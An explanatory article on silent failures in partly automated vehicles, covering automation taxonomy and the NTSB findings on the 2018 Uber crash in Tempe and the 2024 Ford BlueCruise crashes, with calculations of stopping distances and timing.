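# Silent failures in autonomous systems: misclassification, overprediction and unclear handoff in fatal incidents

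## What is a silent failure?

A silent failure is an error in which an automated system keeps operating on incorrect information about its situation and gives no warning, or gives one too late for anyone to act on. The term is used mainly in research on partly automated cars, but investigators of aircraft, train and missile accidents have found similar errors. People have died in such failures, sometimes when every component was working.

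In a more familiar kind of breakdown, a car that steers itself between lane markings loses a camera, a malfunction message appears on the console, the steering function switches off, and the driver takes the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most talk of "levels" of automation, gives this as an example of a "system failure". If the camera works but the software does not recognise a lorry lying on its side across the lane, no message appears, and the car holds its lane and speed. For partly automated cars, the standard does not count temporary lapses caused by the limits of the design as system failures, so this lapse would not count as one.

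In the driving-simulator study *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) define a silent failure in cars as one in which the system stays in control, its internal representation does not match the road, and it issues no takeover request, the signal that tells the driver to take control. They think such failures are probably more common in partly automated cars than failures with a request. That is plausible but hard to check, because silent failures leave no alerts to count.

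A failure is silent when people cannot tell what state the system is in, even if the vehicle's behaviour is obvious. When a car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver feels it at once, but the failure is still silent if nothing indicates to the driver that the software has detected an obstacle that does not exist.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study accidents in complex systems, break the problem into three properties in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Automation is wrong when its model of the world does not match the world, even if its actions suit the model perfectly. It is strong when it has the authority to act on that model. An operator may grant that authority, or designers may build it in, and then the operator may not know about it. It is silent when the people in charge cannot readily observe how it is set up and what it is about to do. Dekker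 and Woods test for silence with two questions from the aviation researcher Earl Wiener: what is it doing now, and what will it do next?

The danger arises when a system is wrong, gives no warning, and can act on its error. A navigation app that shows the wrong street usually gives no warning either, but it cannot steer the car. Dekker and Woods also consider how easily a person can redirect the automation, because a supervisor who has spotted the error still needs a way to stop the system.

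Dekker and Woods's main case is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted on false sensor readings. They count the sensors, the alerts and the override controls as part of the automation, along with the code. They therefore reject the argument, made by many people after the crashes, that the software did what its programmers had written and so the automation had not failed. The narrower definition is useful for debugging the code, but the wider one is better for explaining why people died, since the person at the controls has to deal with the whole system.

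Dekker and Woods trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener warned that a decision-making machine without the power to learn "will be completely literal-minded". He was mostly concerned with goals, because such a machine delivers what its owner asked for even if the owner meant something else. Dekker and Woods extended the idea to cover mistaken models of the world. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener extended his warning to machines that do learn. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically regulated car without a handle for taking over if he found himself "driving smack into a tree". He also doubted fail-safe devices, which direct a breakdown towards a harmless outcome (a pump that empties itself instead of exploding, for example). He thought they work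 against dangers that engineers already understand but do very little against those that nobody has recognised.

Wiener's handle is an early example of what researchers now call a handoff, the passing of control or of a decision between an automated system and a person. The handle helps only a rider who is looking ahead and sees the tree. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the opposite case, an "error of omission", in which a person does not act because the automation gave no alert. People take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts this as a weak form of automation bias when the person relies on the lack of a warning without checking contrary evidence that is easily available.

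### From sensing to action

An automated vehicle turns sensor readings into movement through a chain of steps. Sensing collects camera images and radar or laser returns. Classification sorts detected objects into categories such as pedestrian, car or debris. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and action turns the plan into steering and braking. SAE International divides the driving task along similar lines but does not list prediction as a separate step. Some newer systems run most of the chain inside a single neural network, so their steps are better understood as functions than as separate pieces of software.

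Wang and colleagues note that failures can begin in perception, in decision-making or in control. An invented case shows why the later steps so rarely expose an earlier mistake. An automated car with a person in the driver's seat is doing 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, on a street at dusk. Seventy metres ahead a man kneels in the lane, picking up oranges from a split bag. Hard braking would stop the car in about 14 metres, so the brakes can come on as late as four seconds from now. There is plenty of room, and any of the five steps can waste it:

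- **Sensing.** The headlights of an oncoming van wash out the image. The classification software receives a picture of an empty lane, which is what it receives most of the time.
- **Classification.** The image is good, but the software labels the kneeling shape as a bag of rubbish. This is a misclassification, the assignment of an object or event to the wrong category. "Rubbish" is a permitted label, and the prediction software forecasts, quite properly for rubbish, that it will not step anywhere.
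- **Prediction.** The label is right. Most pedestrians in a road are crossing it, though, so the software forecasts that the man will reach the pavement in three seconds. The planning software receives a smooth, physically possible path that leaves the lane free.
- **Planning.** The forecast is right too, but the software weighs the cost of crossing the centre line too heavily and plans to squeeze past with too little clearance. The steering receives a gentle curve well within the car's limits and follows it to the centimetre.
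- **Action.** The plan is to stop. The braking software applies the right force for dry asphalt, and wet leaves cover the road.

The car is most likely to catch the last of these errors, because it can compare the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it measured. It can't check the label "rubbish" this way. The software can check that the label is on the list and that the path is drivable, but it has no independent way to check that the object is really a man. Designers can partly make up for this by comparing independent sensors, so that a disagreement between camera and radar raises a flag. That works only if the sensors err in different ways. If both detect the man as a low, still lump, their agreement makes the wrong label seem more reliable.

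In the same example, if the software corrects its label after three and a half seconds, with about 21 metres left, the car can still stop if it brakes automatically at once. If it only sounds an alarm, and the driver needs a second and a half to react, the car covers nearly all of those 21 metres before the driver starts to brake. The log will then show a warning that came too late for the driver to use.

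### Two meanings of overprediction

Overprediction means predicting more than the evidence supports. The term covers both overconfidence in a single forecast and forecasting hazards that are not there. The car above is overconfident when it treats the man's walk to the pavement as certain.

A single case cannot show that a system is overconfident, because an event forecast at 90% may fail to happen even when the forecast was sound. Detecting overconfidence requires checking calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, over many cases. If software reports a 99% chance of a clear path on a thousand occasions, about ten of those paths should turn out to be blocked. If fifty are blocked, the software is overconfident, and in each of those fifty cases its reported confidence weighed strongly against slowing down. This kind of overconfidence tends to produce a miss, meaning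 no response to a hazard that exists.

A system that predicts hazards that are not there produces false alarms, and good calibration does not eliminate them. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision. If it brakes whenever the estimated chance of a collision reaches 10%, and that estimate is accurate, about nine in ten of the stops it makes at that threshold are unnecessary. Any fault lies in the threshold, which a designer might defend because the tenth stop saves a life. It is also possible for a badly overconfident system never to brake unnecessarily.

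### Levels of automation

How much a silent failure matters depends on who is responsible for noticing it. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Driver | Driver | Driver |
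| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, on request |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only under set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, while Level 5 must work wherever a typical human driver could drive. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the whole driving task while it is on. Automatic emergency braking is not part of the scale because it acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is Level 0.

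The manufacturer assigns the level, which records who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. A Level 2 driver who is watching a film still has the role of driver. Many manufacturers therefore fit a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera or other sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The international edition of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still current, though ISO has listed it for revision.

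The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times and catch whatever the system misses, with or without an alert. At Level 3, the person may stop supervising but must respond to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre, and to what SAE calls a "request to intervene". The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE uses this term only for Level 3, but many researchers, including Wang and colleagues, also speak of takeover requests at Level 2.

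This arrangement does not cover silent failures. A Level 3 system sends a takeover request when it detects a fault of its own or detects that it is nearing the limits of its permitted conditions. A system that has mislabelled a pedestrian has detected neither, so it sends no request, and the person in the seat has no duty to be watching the road. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the seat.

### Drivers, test operators and remote staff

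The human roles need the same care, because people behind a steering wheel, or at a screen showing a vehicle's cameras, can have very different duties.

A driver does some or all of the driving in real time, which at Level 2 includes supervising the automation. A test operator sits in a vehicle under development and intervenes when it makes a mistake. This work resembles a Level 2 driver's, but under the SAE International standard, a system that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even during testing, when it depends on a human supervisor. A test operator was in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

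A remote assistant responds to the vehicle's requests for help or suggests a path, while the automated system does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes from outside the driver's seat and can overrule the automation. "Remote" can mean in another city or a few steps away, and SAE's definition includes someone who stands beside a self-parking car and holds down a button on the key. Companies and journalists often blur the two jobs, but the difference matters for silent failures because remote assistance, as SAE defines it, begins when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. If the vehicle has misclassified the scene but has a workable plan based on that error, it will not request help.

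### The NTSB and NHTSA

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is one of two US federal agencies that produce much of the public record on these accidents. It investigates air, rail and road accidents and publishes a "probable cause", its formal finding of why an accident happened. This finding does not assign legal liability. The NTSB also issues safety recommendations, but it cannot enforce them.

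The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can seek recalls. Kahn and colleagues recount that, after one of its investigations, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to change the software that monitors drivers' attention. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that new requirements for how automated vehicles must behave on the road were still in development. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would start by asking the public how to assess such systems. In the meantime, NHTSA promises "strong enforcement oversight", according to a statement quoted in Funk's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

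## How did changing labels lead to the death of Elaine Herzberg?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing an automated driving system. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, with a test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

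### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was heading north at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from its left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. She had left the landscaped median and was crossing the start of two left-turn lanes, with the left through lane still between her and the SUV's lane.

The SUV had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The first label in the table came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

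| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left through lane | |
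| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the SUV's path | System plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane; fully in its path | System detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane; fully in its path | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
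| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car began slowing about 1.5 seconds before impact for a right turn at the next junction on its route, not in reaction to Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How a crossing pedestrian became a stationary object

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). The class determined the object's "goal", a default assumption about where it would go. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could project a path from the person's measured movement as long as the label stayed "pedestrian".

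To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's goal with its tracking history, the record of where it had been. It needed at least two positions to work out a speed and direction. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study that fed into the final report, the software stopped using the history collected under the old label whenever the label changed. Herzberg then counted as a new object, and the software had no earlier positions from which to work out that she was moving.

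At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software forecast that the vehicle would stay where it was. Three-tenths of a second later, the software had built up a short history under that label and forecast that the vehicle would drive along the left through lane. Then the label changed back to "other", and the software again forecast that Herzberg would stay still. This happened several times in about a second. At 2.6 seconds the software labelled her a bicycle, which was reasonable because she was pushing one, but the change discarded her history again.

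This instability had no effect on the car's behaviour, because the competing forecasts both left the SUV's lane clear. The system predicted either a stationary object outside that lane or a vehicle driving along the next one, and neither forecast would cause the planning software to slow the car.

The lost history does not fully explain the wrong forecasts. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history but still forecast travel along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. The NTSB describes the inputs to these forecasts but not how the software weighed them, so it is hard to know whether a longer record of sideways movement would have outweighed the goal.

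The design also made no allowance for people who cross between crosswalks. Uber had good reason to plan for such crossings, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. Both NTSB reports state at one point that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. However, the analysis in the NTSB's final report describes software that could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The rule about projecting a pedestrian's path from measured movement would also make no sense if the label were unavailable away from crosswalks. More likely, the software failed to recognise Herzberg, and the correct label would have helped only if it had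 lasted.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg had stepped into the SUV's lane. The software had just relabelled her "other", so it treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, it changed the label back to "bicycle" and predicted that she would travel along the SUV's lane. Only then did the system register an imminent collision, based on her position, although its forecast of her path was still wrong.

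### The one-second delay

The car still did not brake hard, because of a feature that Uber called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres for no reason.

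After that second, the system braked as hard as the two limits allowed if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

These rules fit together badly. Uber defined an emergency as a case in which braking within the limits would not be enough. One second later, a car doing 43 mph is about 19 metres closer and has to brake even harder. The system could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased in the meantime, for example because the other road user had moved. If a person was still in the way, the system would probably give an alert and slow the car gently.

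The one-second delay in effect left the decision to Vasquez, the operator, 1.2 seconds before impact, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that makes many errors. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left fewer safeguards if the operator failed to act.

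The XC90 also had Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold as City Safety, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands. These were real engineering problems, but switching off City Safety left Uber relying on its own system, which, unlike City Safety, would not brake to reduce the force of a crash.

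### Could the car have stopped in time?

A rough calculation from the published positions suggests that Herzberg's movement was enough to predict the collision. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb based on the lane widths. She was therefore moving at about 1.8 metres a second, a brisk walk. At the same pace in a straight line, she would have entered the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software found her there. She would have been a little to the right of the lane's centre when the SUV arrived, which is consistent with the right side of its front end hitting her.

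The software might have needed longer to reach a correct forecast on the road than in a reconstruction, because live sensor data is messier and the SUV was still coming out of a bend when it first detected Herzberg. Even so, a correct forecast two and a half seconds before impact would have left the SUV about 46 metres to stop, and it needed about 42 within Uber's own limits on braking.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The newer software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. The result shows the sensors had collected enough information to save her. It does not show how much the tracking history alone would have helped, because the newer software also allowed for jaywalking, no longer used action suppression and included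 other changes. Uber was also testing the software on a crash its engineers already knew about.

Braking at once, with no other change, might not have prevented the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests put its braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly, but real brakes take time to do so. Full braking would probably have led to a much slower impact, or to none if the delay had given Herzberg time to step clear. Uber's jerk limit would have removed most of that benefit. If the system had started braking at 1.2 seconds but kept to the limit, the SUV would still have been travelling at roughly 30 to 35 mph when it reached her, instead of 39.

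City Safety might have avoided the collision or reduced the speed of impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The SUV slowed enough for her to walk past in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation may overstate the system's performance, because it assumed ideal sensors and Volvo's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the SUV's speed at that point. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general result. On a closed course, a standard XC90 at the same speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

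### What the operator was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before impact. The alert came after that, so it cannot have made her look up.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. To respond similarly before the collision, she would have needed a warning several seconds ahead, but the warning came only a fifth of a second before impact.

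The NTSB analysed the operator's gaze using footage from the car's inward-facing camera. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

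The two sides still disagree about what she was looking at, though on either account it was not the road. Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but its data show that she did not touch it near the time of the crash. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records do not settle this, because they show only what was playing. But the camera recorded her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before the trip, which favours the NTSB's version.

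The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash. To avoid hitting her, the driver had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the SUV towards a colleague in dark clothing could see her from 194 metres away, though the SUV was moving at 5 mph and the test was planned.

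This estimate treats Vasquez as an ordinary driver, but a test operator who sees a pedestrian must also judge whether the car is about to respond. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. Any time an operator spends waiting for the car to slow down uses up part of those 1.9 seconds.

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. The change removed a second observer, who might have seen Herzberg and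 would surely have noticed that a television programme was playing. It also sometimes required the remaining operator to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber prohibited operators from using a phone at the wheel and could dismiss them for it. The company had cameras to enforce the rule, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber still found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Finding that many violations with so few checks should have suggested a wider problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had a clean disciplinary record and had recently earned a performance award.

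The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes Vasquez's work. Her regular shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., four days a week. She had spent 152 hours in vehicles while they drove themselves and had covered the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls the likely result "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. In a statement attached to the final report, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said Uber's managers had become complacent too. In his view, they dropped the second operator partly because the tests had gone so well.

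Nobody at the self-driving division worked full-time on the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

### How the official account changed

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* came out in May 2018, and its account still circulates. The final report, adopted in November 2019, differs in several places.

| | Preliminary report | Final report |
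|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44 mph |
| Order of labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, other, then repeated changes, ending with bicycle |
| Detection of the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Deceleration that counts as emergency braking | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s² |
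| Emergency braking in self-driving mode | Not enabled | Withheld for one second, then allowed only if it would prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | Not part of the design | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Lighting | No direct street lighting where Herzberg crossed | Enough light for an attentive operator to see her |
| Operator's phones | Not in use, according to Vasquez | Personal phone streaming a television programme |

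The numerical changes are small, but the change on braking affects the explanation of the crash. The earlier version suggests that Uber had turned emergency braking off, and a year after the crash Fortune (2019) described it as disabled. The final report describes a system that could brake in an emergency but whose rules prevented it from braking in this one. Press accounts of the later documents also contain errors. For example, IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the driver when action suppression began, which would have given Vasquez one more second of warning than she had.

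The descriptions of the lighting differ because the preliminary report relied on video. Investigators who later visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the recordings suggested.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated vehicles with an operator on board. The state's oversight committee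 for self-driving vehicles had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

The probable cause does not mention the changing labels. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system is bound to make mistakes, so the safety of a test depends on the safeguards around it. That is sensible, but it makes the order of blame look odd, because the NTSB named a lapse in monitoring as the main cause while concluding in the same report that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The best defence of the finding is that Vasquez did more than let her attention drift, since the NTSB says she set up a television programme before she drove off.

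The criminal case also centred on the safety operator. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. That decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Fortune reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family.

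Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), pressed the county to drop the case, but the case went ahead. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, Newsday reported, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Morrison replied that Uber shared the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the vehicle alone. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) lists the offence as "undesignated", meaning the court could reclassify it from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

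## Why did two hands-free Fords not brake for stopped cars?

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved production cars with private drivers, unlike Uber's prototype SUV, which had a paid operator at the wheel. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways as long as they keep watching the road.

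At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the other Ford hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. He was getting out of his car, and the driver of the Prius was standing next to it. Both men died. The two Ford drivers had minor injuries.

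The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. In both, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. Investigators found no mechanical defect in either Ford, and the weather was clear and dry.

### Two functions that could have braked

BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car behind slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both Fords, is a separate function that could also have slowed them.

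Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed, which the NTSB puts at 65 mph and NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts at 62 mph. Both Fords were travelling well above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the cruise control can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, but not to one that stopped before the sensors picked it up.

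Under this rule, the cruise control would have held its speed even if the sensors had identified the stopped cars perfectly. The owner's manual warns that the function is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the cut-off. Judging by the NTSB's description of the display, nothing on the dashboard marks it either. This is a clear case of what Dekker and Woods call silence, because a driver who speeds up from 60 to 70 mph cannot tell that the car has stopped responding to a class of obstacle.

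Emergency braking has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it works for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, although detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. But it brakes only when the combined radar and camera evidence reaches the top of a 0-to-5 confidence scale. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night.

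Safety tests at the time would not have exposed the problem. The US government's test of emergency braking for a stopped car went up to 25 mph, and the European equivalent went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both.

### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The Mach-E combines data from its radar and its forward camera, a technique called sensor fusion. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but identifies objects poorly. A camera is better at recognising a car but works less well in the dark. In Philadelphia, the module that runs BlueCruise stored the last two seconds of this combined data, at five readings a second. It recorded only the "lead vehicle", the one the software classified as ahead in the Ford's lane.

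| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Lead vehicle | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 233 feet ahead, 15 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 233 feet ahead, 16 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 49 feet ahead, 1.5 feet to the left | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 26 feet ahead, 2.4 feet to the left | 0 |
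| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 |

The camera software registered no threat during those two seconds, and the module recorded no blockage or fault in the camera. The system never requested emergency braking. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help, and the module does not record whether the warning sounded.

Those are the recorded facts. The explanation that connects them is partly the NTSB's inference, and some links are firmer than others.

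The stationary object was almost certainly the Elantra, because its distance and lane position match the Elantra's. The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis. Its driver told police she had swerved to avoid stopped vehicles and lost control, and its tyre marks run through the area. The module did not identify the vehicle, but the recorded position fits a car that had just moved into the centre lane, slightly beyond the Elantra.

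The reason the car did not brake is less certain. The camera had registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone, and that the system may not have accepted radar alone as grounds for emergency braking. This fits Ford's description of its design. The NTSB also attributes the lack of braking to the system's low confidence that the Elantra was a threat. However, the module also recorded a confidence of 0 for the moving car and for the second in which it recorded no car. The zero may be a default value, in which case the software had not yet assessed the Elantra.

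It is also unclear how long the Genesis hid the Elantra from the Ford's sensors, because the stored data begin when the Genesis was already in the next lane. The blocked view cannot be the whole explanation, however. A low-resolution image from the Ford's camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person on its left, but the system recorded no lead vehicle then or for almost half a second afterwards.

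In San Antonio, the same module failed to record the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. Other data show only that emergency braking was on and that the system did not request braking. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The driver of a car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, by her estimate at least five seconds before the crash.

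### How late was too late?

A car's minimum stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 71 mph (31.7 metres a second), with firm braking of 0.8 g (7.8 metres per second squared), that distance is about 64 metres, or 210 feet. The NTSB calculates that the Ford was 208.9 feet from the Elantra two seconds before impact.

Two seconds was therefore close to the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. The exact moment depends on the grip and the brakes. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to build up force, the Ford would have hit the Elantra at a little over 20 mph. With the same delay but a deceleration of 1 g, it would have stopped about 20 feet short. The NTSB uses 1 g in another calculation and considers it typical for such a car on a dry, level road.

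The system detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when full braking at 0.8 g could have slowed the Ford only from 72 mph to about 64. The outcome would probably have been much the same if Ford had let the car brake on the radar signal alone, without requiring high confidence. It mattered more that the system recorded no stopped car during the preceding second and a half. The stored data do not show whether the radar received no usable reflection from the Elantra in that time or whether the software received one and discarded it.

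The Ford's speed made the crash harder to avoid and more severe. The limit was 45 mph because of roadworks, and at that speed the stopping distance is about 85 feet. With no other traffic in the way, a driver going 45 mph would have had the Elantra's position in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five. The cruise control's rule against responding to stationary vehicles would not have applied at that speed. Even if the system had still detected the Elantra only 49 feet away, full braking would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. People inside a car usually survive such a collision, although a man standing beside it might not.

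### Why designers discount a stopped car

Radar is good at picking out moving vehicles because they approach at a different speed from their surroundings. But when a car is travelling at 70 mph, a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all approach it at 70 mph. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly, so they can confuse a bridge over the lane with a car in it. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may therefore delay or rule out emergency braking for a stationary object that only radar has detected.

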